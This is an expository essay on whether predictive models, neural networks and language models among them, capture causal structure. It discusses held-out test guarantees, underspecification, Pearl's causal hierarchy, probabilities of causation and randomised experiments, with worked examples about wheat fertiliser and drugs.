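# Counterfactuals, hypothesis tests and controlled experiments as tests of whether a model has learned structure of the world

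## What does it mean for a model to have learned structure of the world?

A model can predict a process accurately without capturing what drives it. Statisticians and philosophers of science have long asked how to tell when a model has done both. The question now comes up constantly about neural networks, which predict text, video and protein shapes, though their makers often cannot say what the networks have learned.

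Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the square of the time it takes to complete an orbit is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. These patterns gave the planets' positions with great precision. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained them with laws of motion and a law of gravity, in which the pull between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. Kepler's rules follow from Newton's laws, and either would serve about equally well for an astronomer who only wants to know where Mars will be next spring.

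Unlike Kepler's rules, which don't include mass, Newton's laws can predict what would happen if the sun's mass doubled overnight. The Earth would be moving too slowly to stay in a circular orbit, so it would fall into an ellipse that, at its closest, brought it to a third of its present distance from the sun. The year would shrink to about 141 days. Nobody has observed this, but physicists would trust the prediction because the same laws have held up around Jupiter and other stars, where the masses are different.

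In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask whether foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, have moved from Kepler's kind of success to Newton's. They mention a parallel from biology, where animal breeders could predict the traits of offspring long before Mendel had a theory of heredity. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), says that many people expect to find causal abstractions inside these networks that capture both the order of events and the simple mechanisms behind them.

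A fitted model, such as a trained neural network, has parameters (adjustable numbers) that someone has tuned until the model's outputs match a body of data. The training distribution is the population of cases from which those data came. Developers usually set aside some of the data before fitting, and held-out accuracy is how well the model predicts them. Structure means whatever stays fixed in the process behind the data when circumstances or actions change. For example, Newton's law of gravity is structure, while the sun's present mass is a circumstance. Extrapolation is prediction for cases unlike those in the training distribution.

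The term "world model" is looser, and broadly means a representation of a domain's states and how they change, which a person or a machine can use to predict or plan. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) acknowledge that researchers have reached no consensus, and propose defining a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to the next, built with limited computing resources. Vafa and colleagues use a simpler definition, in which a world model is a set of possible states plus a rule that assigns each input to a state. Data fit the world model if the outcome depends on the input only through its state. For example, two stretches of orbit that end with the same masses, positions and velocities are in the same state, even if their earlier paths differed.

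### Four kinds of data nobody has collected

In an imaginary farming region, wheat fields differ only in soil quality, which surveyors score from 0 to 10, and in the amount of nitrogen fertiliser applied, measured in kilograms per hectare. Farmers put more nitrogen on poorer soil. A seed company fits a model to thousands of past harvests and wants to use it on harvests the company has no record of.

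The easiest request is about another field in the same region, farmed the same way, that happened not to be in the company's files. The field is a new case from the same population.

Or a farmer may try 200 kilograms of nitrogen where nobody has ever used more than 100. The model's prediction is then an extrapolation. It will be good if the pattern in the model continues above 100 kilograms, but we can't tell from the records alone whether it does.

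Next, suppose the government orders every farmer to add an extra 30 kilograms of nitrogen. The company now needs to know the result of an intervention, which sets a variable from outside instead of leaving it to whatever normally determines it. Many fields will get amounts that already appear in the old records, but for a different reason. In those records, 90 kilograms indicated a poor field. After the order, a middling field whose farmer would have chosen 60 gets 90, so the same amount now goes with better soil. Soil is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause (nitrogen) and the outcome (the harvest) and so can create a misleading association between them.

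Finally, a farmer whose field gave 5.2 tonnes per hectare last year with 60 kilograms of nitrogen asks what it would have given that year with 90. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. A trial on new fields next year can measure the average effect of extra nitrogen, but nobody can rerun last summer with its particular hailstorm. Counterfactual reasoning uses the field's actual yield, which carries some information about that summer. Defining interventions and counterfactuals exactly requires the mathematics of causal models. The question about a doubled sun is an intervention if it concerns next year and a counterfactual if it concerns last year.

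### What a held-out test guarantees

For new cases from the same population the guarantee is strong, and it has a proof. Suppose the company's model predicts only whether a field will reach 5.5 tonnes per hectare, so that each prediction is right or wrong. Across the whole region the model has some true error rate, which nobody knows. The company draws n fields at random and counts the mistakes. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the observed rate can stray from the true one:

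P(|observed error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test fields, ε is √(3.69 / 20,000), or 0.0136. So if the model gets 8 percent of the 10,000 fields wrong, its error rate for the region is between about 6.6 and 9.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For an error rate this low, sharper formulas narrow the margin to about half a percentage point. Halving the margin requires four times as many fields.

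The calculation uses neither the size of the region nor any information about how the model works, so a neural network and a person flipping a coin would get the same margin. In *No free delivery service*, Nickel (2024) finds the method beautiful because all its assumptions are about how the test cases were collected rather than about the model.

The assumptions are still demanding. The test fields must come from the population the company cares about, each draw must be independent of the others, and nobody may use the results to choose the model. A company that tries 1,000 models on the same 10,000 fields and keeps the best one needs a margin of 2.3 points instead of 1.4, because one of the models may have been lucky. Dependence between draws is harder to spot. Ten thousand fields from a single summer share that summer's weather, so they may provide little more information about other summers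 than one observation would. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (Malik, 2020) shows how this kind of hidden dependence makes cross-validation, in which researchers hold out different parts of the data in turn, overestimate how well a model will perform.

The error rate is also an average. If 2 percent of the region's fields lie on sand, a model that is wrong about every one of them adds only two percentage points to its error rate. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality applies only to that region, farmed in that way. It doesn't cover 200 kilograms of nitrogen, the government's order or the farmer's question about last year.

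### Equal scores, different functions

It is easy to construct a case where two models pass the same test and only one of them is right. Suppose all the farmers follow the same advice, which sets nitrogen at 100 minus 10 times the soil score. And suppose the harvest, in tonnes per hectare, really comes from this formula:

A: 2 + 0.5 × soil + 0.02 × nitrogen

Here is another formula, which leaves soil out:

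B: 7 − 0.03 × nitrogen

On a field with a soil score of 4, the advice is to use 60 kilograms of fertiliser, and both formulas predict 5.2 tonnes. They agree on every field where the farmer follows the advice. This includes every field in the records and the held-out data, so their test scores are identical, and ten million more such records would not distinguish them. If someone adds another 30 kilograms to that field, formula A predicts that the yield rises to 5.8 tonnes, while formula B predicts that it falls to 4.3.

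Nitrogen at 90 kilograms and a soil score of 4 are each ordinary, but the combination is new. Extrapolating to higher amounts of nitrogen is no safer. Another formula could match A up to 100 kilograms and then fall steeply, because overfed wheat grows tall and topples over, and no record would contradict it. This also fits Malik's argument that predictive models are unreliable guides to the underlying system and are sensitive to changes in it and to people's reactions.

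When several functions fit the data, a learning system's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Vafa and colleagues define inductive bias as the functions an algorithm tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, show that this is true of every system. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible guessing methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Each method's average error rate over the eight histories is one half, so a method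 that expects more of the same does no better on average than one that always expects a change.

Wolpert took this to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald convincingly object that this goes too far. The average gives every history equal weight, and if every history is equally likely, the past carries no information about the future. No method can learn anything in such a world, so none does better than another. Without the equal weighting, we can conclude only that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has a bias that suits some worlds and not others.

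Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that, in practice, most standard methods use both data and a set of candidate functions chosen by a person. The mathematical guarantees hold relative to that choice. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues similarly that, when scientists use machine learning, assumptions enter as they frame the problem, collect and clean the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. In Andrews's account, researchers who try to do without theory end up mistaking statistical artefacts for structure.

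In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed that the problem also occurs in ordinary engineering, where the candidate functions are far more complex than two straight lines. They called a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong performance on held-out data. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters, among other things. The copies all scored about 75.9 percent on held-out photographs, but their scores varied more on stress tests, which use pictures that deliberately differ from the training pictures in some way.

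D'Amour and colleagues also gave an example from epidemiology that doesn't involve a neural network. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the number of infected people at first grows at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. A transmission rate of 0.2 a day with a recovery rate of 0.1 therefore produces the same early curve as 1.1 with 1.0, and both pairs fit the first weeks of data equally well. But the slower rates lead to 15 percent of the population being infected at the peak, compared with 0.4 percent for the faster ones. In the pairs D'Amour and colleagues used, the peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

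Their study is several years old, and larger models behave differently in some respects. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in their random seed. At successive points in training, they measured how much the models' probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of one) differed. After a short initial phase, the models' predictions quickly became more similar, then quickly diverged, then slowly converged again. The larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. Size therefore seems to remove some of the arbitrariness. But the large models could still agree on the wrong function, because a bias they all share would lead every one of them to formula B.

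Models can also behave alike but work differently inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked copies of Pythia-14M, a small language model, as they got better at telling apart the senses of ambiguous words. The copies improved along similar curves, but the attention heads most involved (components that bring in information from other words) were in different layers in different copies.

Picking the best copy is not a dependable remedy, because a copy that does well on one test set may not do well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlation between the copies' results on one test set and their results on another was at least 96.6 percent. For Mars Frost, a collection of images of Mars,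 it fell as low as 31.1 percent.

### When nobody chose the data

The guarantee for new cases from the same population requires a random sample of that population. Researchers can sample wheat fields at random, but much of the data behind modern AI is a by-product of social life. For example, people rate the films they chose to watch and write down the facts they found worth recording. Nickel calls this passive data collection and proves that, under certain assumptions, held-out tests on such data can't establish how well a model will do on new cases from the population.

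In a table of film ratings, each row is a user of a film service, each column is a film, and each cell holds the rating that user would give that film. Only a few cells are visible. The aim is to predict all of them, with obscure films counting as much as popular ones. The question is whether we can infer a model's error over the whole table from its error on the visible cells.

Nickel assumes only that the table has a rank of at most k, which means roughly that k hidden traits of users and films generate all the ratings. The visible cells then determine the table only if every user and every film belongs to a k-core, a group whose members each have at least k ratings within the group. Otherwise, infinitely many tables fit the data, and they can differ without limit on the hidden cells. If the true table is drawn uniformly at random from those that fit, the probability that any estimate comes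 within a given distance of the true error is zero. This applies both to plain test scores and to the reweighted estimates that statisticians use to correct for biased samples.

Social data are sparse and uneven, which limits where a held-out test can be valid. A few films get a huge number of ratings while most get hardly any, and a few users give most of the ratings. With figures matched to Book Crossing, a dataset of book ratings, a held-out test can be valid for every user if the table has rank 8. The share of users for whom it can be valid falls to at most 58.8 percent at rank 10, 11.3 percent at rank 20, and 0.2 percent at rank 100.

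Nickel also tried this on the 100,000 real ratings in the MovieLens benchmark, fitting 100 different tables of rank 50 to them. Every table reproduced the observed ratings almost exactly. On the ratings nobody had given, two tables typically differed by 23 to 49 percent of the full range, depending on the pair. For a model of rank 60, the condition for a valid test held for 67 percent of the users who were technicians but only 14 percent of those who were homemakers.

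The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the true table is picked uniformly at random from all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to Wolpert applies here too. The true table need not be a random choice, and someone with good reason to expect a narrower range of tastes could rule out most of the tables that fit. But even without the assumption, many tables fit the data, and the reasons for preferring one have to come from outside the test.

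Nickel also states limits to the theorem. Tests stay valid for the population as sampled, so a service concerned only with the kinds of choices its customers already make can trust its scores. They also stay valid inside the dense core and for data gathered by deliberate random sampling. Nickel extends the argument to question answering by language models by treating facts as triples of subject, predicate and object and giving every possible triple equal weight, which is an unusual target compared with what most users want from a chatbot. The result concerns what a test can certify, so a model might be right about every hidden cell even if nobody could learn this from the available data. Nickel's remedy is to collect more data, chosen to enlarge the dense core.

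### Two positions on what prediction can teach

Mathematics does not settle what actual networks have learned, and researchers come to that question with opposite expectations.

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, hold that prediction from past data cannot go beyond those data. They imagine a language model from 1633, trained on everything in print by then. They argue that it would reject Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the sun, because texts by Aristotle, Ptolemy and their followers would far outnumber any others. Their longest example is flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can fly, and wrongly concluded from this that a machine carrying a person never would. The Wright brothers believed human flight was possible even though the available data did not support it. They broke the problem into lift, propulsion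 and steering, and ran experiments to get the data they lacked. Felin and Sako (2025), in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, call this human ability "counter-to-data" reasoning. They also credit the founders of Airbnb with it, since lodging experts had dismissed the idea of strangers renting out their homes.

The argument is strongest about new data. Nobody could choose between formulas A and B by rereading the old records, but adding extra nitrogen to one strip of field would show which is right. The argument is less persuasive about what a fitted model can output. Such a model does more than repeat what is most common in its data, because it computes a function that also gives outputs for inputs that never occurred, and some of those outputs may be right. The 1633 model is a thought experiment, and the failures in the 2025 column, such as puzzles with scrambled alphabets, are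 those of systems from 2024 or earlier. Felin and Holweg concede in a footnote that future AI systems might replicate the kinds of reasoning they describe as uniquely human.

People on the other side think a model has to learn what produces varied data to predict them well enough. The wheat example makes this plausible. Formula B works only while every farmer follows the same advice. If the records also include places where farmers follow different advice, or none, B starts to fail on held-out fields while A keeps working. As the data become more varied, fewer shortcuts work, and a model that can't memorise every case does best with a compact description of the process that produces the data.

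The Shanghai team applies this reasoning to video. Unlabelled everyday footage shows that objects persist when they are out of sight, that rigid things differ from soft ones, and how causes lead to effects in sequence. A model that compresses this footage in the right way should keep the physical structure and discard the lighting and texture. In their view, the diversity of the data limits how far a system can generalise, while architecture and computing power affect only how efficiently it reaches that limit.

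This argument also has a gap, because variety removes only the shortcuts it exposes. The model could still rely on separate rules that each work only in some cases, which is roughly what Vafa and colleagues reported for a network that predicted orbits very well. The Shanghai team also accept that some of the most important events, such as rare and dangerous failures, may never appear in a fixed dataset.

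So whether a network can learn structure of the world from existing data depends largely on how much of the variation that an experimenter would create on purpose already occurs in that data. If some farmers ignored the advice and their harvests are in the records, a network could learn formula A without anyone planting a trial. Otherwise, it could learn the formula only through its inductive bias or from a new experiment.

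## What can data say about things that were not done?

Statisticians would express the farmer's question about last year's harvest in terms of potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced these for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them to other data in 1974. For a drug that a patient either takes or doesn't, Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the drug, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). We see Y(1) if the patient takes the drug and Y(0) otherwise, but never both. The average effect is easier to estimate, because we can compare the average outcomes of two similar groups, one that takes the drug and one that doesn't. This assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which is false for vaccines, for example.

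Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a bet to distinguish interventions from counterfactuals. A person is offered $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, calls heads, and loses. Intervening to change the call from heads to tails makes no difference to average winnings. But this coin landed tails, so the counterfactual is that the person would have won $10,000 by calling tails.

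### Seeing, doing and imagining

Computing a counterfactual requires a description of how the outcomes come about. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses structural causal models, which have four parts: observed variables, unobserved inputs, an equation for each observed variable that computes it from other variables and inputs, and a probability distribution over the unobserved inputs. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

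The wheat region becomes such a model if we add weather, which nobody recorded and which averages out to zero:

nitrogen = 100 − 10 × soil

harvest = 2 + 0.5 × soil + 0.02 × nitrogen + weather

Suppose a field with a soil score of 4 got 60 kilograms of nitrogen and yielded 4.7 tonnes. To find out what it would have yielded with 90, we first infer the unobserved input, which here is the weather. The equation gives 5.2 tonnes in average weather, so the weather must have reduced the harvest by half a tonne. Next we replace the nitrogen equation with the constant 90. Then we recompute the harvest with the same bad weather and get 5.3 tonnes. These steps are usually called abduction, action and prediction. If we skipped abduction, we would get 5.8 tonnes, which is the average for all fields with that soil and 90 kilograms. When the evidence leaves several values of the unobserved inputs possible,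 abduction gives a probability for each, and the answer is a probability too.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented disease to show how much the answers can differ between levels. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. A drug raises the survival rate of resistant patients from 70 to 100 percent, but lowers that of the other patients from 30 percent to zero. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this model only resistant patients have.

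| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What share of patients who took the drug survived? | 74% |
| Seeing | What share of patients who didn't take it survived? | 32% |
| Doing | What share would survive if everyone took it? | 25% |
| Doing | What share would survive if nobody took it? | 40% |
| Imagining | Of those who went without it and died, what share would it have saved? | 2% |
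| Imagining | Of those who went without it and survived, what share would it have killed? | 89% |

When doctors choose who gets the drug, 44 percent of patients survive, which is more than would survive if everyone or no one took it. Someone who had only the survival records might recommend the drug to everyone, which would be disastrous, and someone who had only the results of a trial might mistakenly ban it.

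### Two coins that no experiment can tell apart

All the answers in the table come from known equations. Usually we don't know the equations, and then even perfect experiments may not be enough to answer the last kind of question. Pearl devised a classic example, and Bareinboim and colleagues use a version of it.

Let X be 1 if a patient takes a drug and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. A fair coin flip determines X. A second fair coin flip, U, represents a trait of the patient that nobody can measure. In model A, Y equals X when U is 1 and the opposite of X when U is 0. In model B, Y equals U, so the drug has no effect.

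| U | Model A, without drug | Model A, with drug | Model B, without drug | Model B, with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | recovers | dies | dies | dies |
| 1 | dies | recovers | recovers | recovers |

In both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y appears in a quarter of the records. Half the patients recover whether an experimenter gives everyone the drug or withholds it from everyone. Even a trial with a million patients would look the same under either model, and most people would conclude that the drug is useless. That is true in model B, but in model A the drug determines whether each patient lives or dies.

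If a patient took the drug and died, we can infer by abduction that U was 0 under either model. If we then set X to 0 and recompute, model A implies that the patient would have recovered without the drug, while model B implies that the patient would have died anyway.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the probability that a patient would recover with the drug and die without it. It is 1/2 in model A and 0 in model B.

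How much can an experiment tell us about this probability in general? Let p₁ be the recovery rate when everyone gets the drug and p₀ the rate when nobody does. Every patient is either helped (recovers only with the drug), harmed (recovers only without it), certain to recover or certain to die. So the shares of these groups satisfy:

helped + certain to recover = p₁

harmed + certain to recover = p₀

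helped + certain to die = 1 − p₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives helped = p₁ − p₀ + harmed. No share can be negative, so the helped share is at least p₁ − p₀ and at least 0. The first and third lines show that it can't exceed p₁ or 1 − p₀. Therefore:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Any value in this range is possible, because we can always choose the other three shares to fit. With both recovery rates at 1/2, the range runs from 0 to 1/2. Model B gives 0 and model A gives 1/2.

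*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) derives these bounds and shows how records of ordinary practice can narrow them. In the trial of the drug for the invented disease, 25 percent of patients survived with the drug and 40 percent without it. These results alone put the share of patients helped anywhere from 0 to 25 percent. But when doctors chose who got the drug, 44.2 percent survived, which is 4.2 points more than if nobody had taken it, so the drug must help at least 4.2 percent of patients. Anyone the drug would harm must appear in the records either as a treated patient who died (7.5 percent) or as an untreated one who survived (22.7 percent), so at most 30.2 percent are harmed. The trial's survival rates imply that the harmed share is 15 points larger than the helped share, so at most 15.2 percent are helped. The true figure in the model is 7.5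 percent.

For the two coins, the records add nothing, and the range stays at 0 to 1/2.

### What "almost all models" means

The coins could be a freak case. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that they are typical, in a result called the causal hierarchy theorem.

According to one part of the theorem, every structural causal model has a counterpart that produces exactly the same observations but different results under some intervention. For example, suppose each patient has two hidden coins, takes a drug if the coins match, and recovers if the first coin is heads. Half of those who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. Now suppose the drug would also cure anyone whose first coin is tails and whose second is heads. These patients never take it, because their coins don't match, so the records would be the same. But if everyone took the drug, three quarters would recover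 instead of half.

The other part of the theorem is about getting from doing to imagining. Exceptions exist here, but almost no model is one. The probabilities that a model assigns to every combination of potential outcomes define a point in a space with many dimensions, and "almost no model" means that the exceptions have zero volume in that space. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space has zero probability of being an exception.

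With one drug and one outcome, we can plot the recovery rates p₁ and p₀ along the sides of a square. The upper and lower bounds on the helped share meet only if one of the rates is exactly 0 or 1, so the exceptions lie on the edges of the square, which have no area. Anywhere inside, we can replace a few patients who would recover with or without the drug, and equally many who would die either way, with equal numbers of patients the drug helps and patients it harms (or do the reverse). This changes the helped share but neither recovery rate. The general proof uses the same sort of swap.

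Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a version that doesn't rely on volume, which depends on how one chooses to measure the space. They showed that, among all possible collections of experimental results, those that settle every counterfactual form a "meager" set. A meager set consists of pieces that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on, each so thin that every region of the space, however small, contains a smaller region that the piece misses entirely. The edges of the square are an example.

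Meagerness limits what statistical tests can establish. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests that rarely accept it when it is false and become practically certain to accept it when it is true as the data grow. For example, "The drug cures more than 99 percent of patients" is verifiable, but "The drug cures everyone" isn't, because 10,000 cures in a row are also what we would expect from a drug that fails once in ten million. If a verifiable hypothesis is true, it has to stay true when the probabilities change by a tiny amount. No hypothesis that holds only within a meager set has this property. So nobody can statistically verify an assumption strong enough to let us infer arbitrary counterfactuals from experimental results, even with unlimited data from every conceivable experiment.

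Researchers often assume that a drug harms nobody, which is called monotonicity. The share of people the drug helps is then exactly p₁ − p₀, and the answer to the two-coin puzzle is 0. But monotonicity is true in model B and false in model A, and no trial can show which model is correct. Data can sometimes refute monotonicity, but a failure to refute it doesn't show that it is true. With the invented disease, for example, giving everyone the drug lowers survival, so the drug must harm someone.

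Both versions of the theorem are about the space of mathematically possible models. They don't show how often the exceptions occur in practice, just as Wolpert's average over all possible histories doesn't show which histories to expect. A lamp that is on exactly when its switch is on is an exception, as is any other fully deterministic system, and engineers build such systems all the time.

### What partial knowledge can settle

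Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem shows that causal inference needs assumptions from outside the data, but they say it does not rule out such inference. Some of these assumptions are modest. For example, knowing which variables directly affect which others is often enough to infer the effects of an intervention from observations.

A range can also be good enough. If 95 percent of patients recover with a drug and 3 percent recover without it, the drug helps between 92 and 95 percent of them. The theorem still applies, since the experiment doesn't determine the exact share, but few people would care about a three-point range.

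In lawsuits over toxic exposure, courts want to know whether a plaintiff who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, the probability of this is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If 30 percent of exposed people and 10 percent of unexposed people fall ill, the probability is at least two thirds. Courts have often required RR to be above 2, which guarantees that the exposure was more likely than not to have been necessary for the illness. The rule is conservative, because the true probability can be above one half even when RR is below 2. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) addresses how much data is needed to estimate such probabilities.

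Pearl (2018) applied the hierarchy to AI in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arguing that the learning systems of the time worked almost entirely at the level of seeing. In Pearl's view, a system that only optimises some property of the observed data can't reason about actions, however sophisticated it is and however much data it has.

This is persuasive for a network fitted to harvest records or shopping receipts, but much less so for a language model, because its training text includes reports of experiments. Suppose a medical journal reports that 25 percent of patients assigned to a drug survived, compared with 40 percent of those assigned to go without it. A network that predicts this sentence well has captured the result of an intervention, even though its training was passive. Text also contains Newton's laws, descriptions of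 how drugs work, and many other statements about mechanisms, which are the kind of outside knowledge the theorem requires. So the theorem gives no reason to think that language models must be limited to the level of seeing.

Networks trained on published reports are still limited, because the reports cover only the experiments that people ran and chose to write up. A network could reproduce all of those results and still get the next one wrong. Even a complete set of trial results would not distinguish coin model A from coin model B. To tell them apart, the network would need text that includes correct information about the mechanism.

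### Should anyone ask about individual cases?

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that statistics can do without counterfactuals. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000), he objected that nobody can observe them, and that conclusions may depend on assumptions about them that nobody can check. Dawid contrasts two questions about a headache. "Will it help if I take aspirin?" is a request for a forecast, which trials can provide. "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" is about a world that never existed. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he calls the legitimate kind of question "hypothetical forecasting".

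Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, apply this to medicine. In their example, 49 percent of patients recover with a treatment and 21 percent without it. The treatment therefore helps between 28 and 49 percent of them and harms up to 21 percent. Pearl and Scott Mueller had proposed considering the probabilities of benefit and harm when choosing treatments. Dawid and Senn reply that, if doctors can't tell these patients apart, treating all of them produces the most recoveries, whatever the true percentages helped and harmed. They find it hard to call a rule ethical if it leads to any other choice, because fewer patients would recover.

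Dawid and Senn are right about that decision, but the counterfactual still matters for what to do next. In coin model A, a test that detected U would let doctors save every patient by giving the drug only to those it helps, whereas in model B no such test could save anyone. Researchers deciding whether to look for such a test would want to know which model is true. Dawid and Senn could fairly answer that an ordinary trial will distinguish the models once someone can measure U, so the useful part of the question was about a future experiment.

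The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) agrees with Dawid that no data can test claims about how Y(1) and Y(0) are related in the same patient. But data can refute claims about either one separately, such as the claim that 80 percent of patients would recover with the drug.

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, argued that data can test some counterfactual claims. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different, and physicists test the law without running two currents through the resistor at once. To test whether aspirin cured someone's last headache, Pearl suggested testing the same people repeatedly. If aspirin did cure the last headache, it should be more likely than average to cure that person's next one.

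Whether this works depends on how long the unobserved inputs last. Suppose the patients in the coin example have a recurring, nonfatal illness. If U is a permanent trait, a few episodes with and without the drug will separate the models, because in model A each patient's recovery depends on the drug, while in model B each patient either always recovers or never does. If U is a fresh coin flip at each episode, no number of episodes will separate them. Pearl acknowledged that the test requires people's characteristics to stay the same, and argued that this assumption is also testable in principle.

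Recovery may also be pure chance, with no hidden coin at all. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) develops an account of counterfactuals without the assumptions that Dawid finds unwarranted. On this account, if a causal model is complete, meaning that there is nothing more to discover about the causes, the potential outcomes must be independent of each other. For the coins, the share helped would then be 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, halfway between the answers from A and B.

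Some counterfactuals can be tested directly by experiment. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, study systems in which an experimenter can give different versions of the same input to different mechanisms at the same time. For example, an engineer might feed different readings to two parts of a machine that normally share a sensor. Park and Lee stress that a counterfactual can be definable even if nobody has the equipment to test it.

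### Rerunning the same case

Dawid and Senn make an exception for deterministic systems that we fully understand, where we can know both potential outcomes in advance. We don't fully understand trained neural networks, but they are usually deterministic, so we can get both potential outcomes for a single case by running the network again on the same image with one thing changed.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this. The method starts with every candidate model that fits the observations. It repeatedly finds an intervention on which some candidates disagree, tries it on the real system, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no permitted intervention below a chosen cost can distinguish the remaining candidates. More than one may remain,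 but if the true model was among the original candidates, they all agree with it on every such intervention, including those nobody ran.

No amount of observation can guarantee that a model predicts the effects of interventions correctly. Khanzadeh and colleagues proved that if two models fit the observations but disagree on 40 percent of interventions, any method that uses only observations will, on average, get at least 20 percent of all interventions wrong for at least one model that fits.

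The researchers tried the method on images of three handwritten digits. One is a "pointer" whose value determines whether the left or the right digit counts, and the task is to decide whether that digit is 5 or more. In the training images, high digits were reddish and low digits greenish. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images. But the networks had learned to rely on colour, and when the researchers changed a single digit's colour or shape, 26 percent of their answers were wrong, judged by the digits' shapes.

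The researchers then audited 18 specially built networks, some relying on shape and others on colour. With small changes to the images, the method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what a network was responding to. For 96 percent of the images, one of the candidate descriptions of the network was correct, and all 1,728 runs on those images ended with a correct certificate. On the other images, 12 percent of the certificates were wrong.

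The most instructive failures came from three networks with a hidden bypass around a component that every candidate treated as essential. Certificates about changes to the image still held. But when the method could also set that component directly and the cost limit was high, 97 percent of runs ended with a false certificate. The method tries only interventions on which the candidates disagree, so it never exposes a mistake they all share. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69 percent of the false certificates.

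## How does a controlled experiment test a model?

Khanzadeh and colleagues could run a network twice on the same image with one thing changed, whereas an experimenter working with wheat has to compare different fields, because the same field can't go through the same summer twice.

Suppose the seed company wants to know whether an extra 30 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare would raise harvests. If every farmer adds the nitrogen and harvests go up, the cause may have been a wet spring. A control group of fields that don't get the extra nitrogen solves this problem because those fields have the same spring. But if farmers choose which fields to treat, soil quality may be a confounder again. With random assignment, a lottery picks the fields, so no feature of a field influences whether it gets the nitrogen, including soil quality and features that nobody has thought to measure.

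In a hypothetical trial, four fields would yield 3, 4, 5 and 6 tonnes per hectare without extra nitrogen, and the nitrogen adds 0.6 tonnes to each. A lottery picks two of them to treat. If it picks the two poorest, the treated fields average 4.1 tonnes and the others 5.5, so nitrogen seems to do harm, with an effect of −1.4. The other five possible pairs give −0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.6. All six results average exactly 0.6, the true effect. If the farmers always treated their two poorest fields, they would get −1.4 every time.

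This works for any number of fields. Suppose the lottery picks m fields out of N. Let Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) be the potential outcomes of field i with and without the extra nitrogen, and let Zᵢ be 1 if the lottery picks the field and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between the two groups' average harvests is:

D = (1/m) Σ ZᵢYᵢ(1) − (1/(N−m)) Σ (1−Zᵢ)Yᵢ(0)

Every field has the same chance of treatment, m/N. Over all possible lotteries, then, Zᵢ averages m/N and 1−Zᵢ averages (N−m)/N. When we substitute these, m and N−m cancel:

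average of D = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

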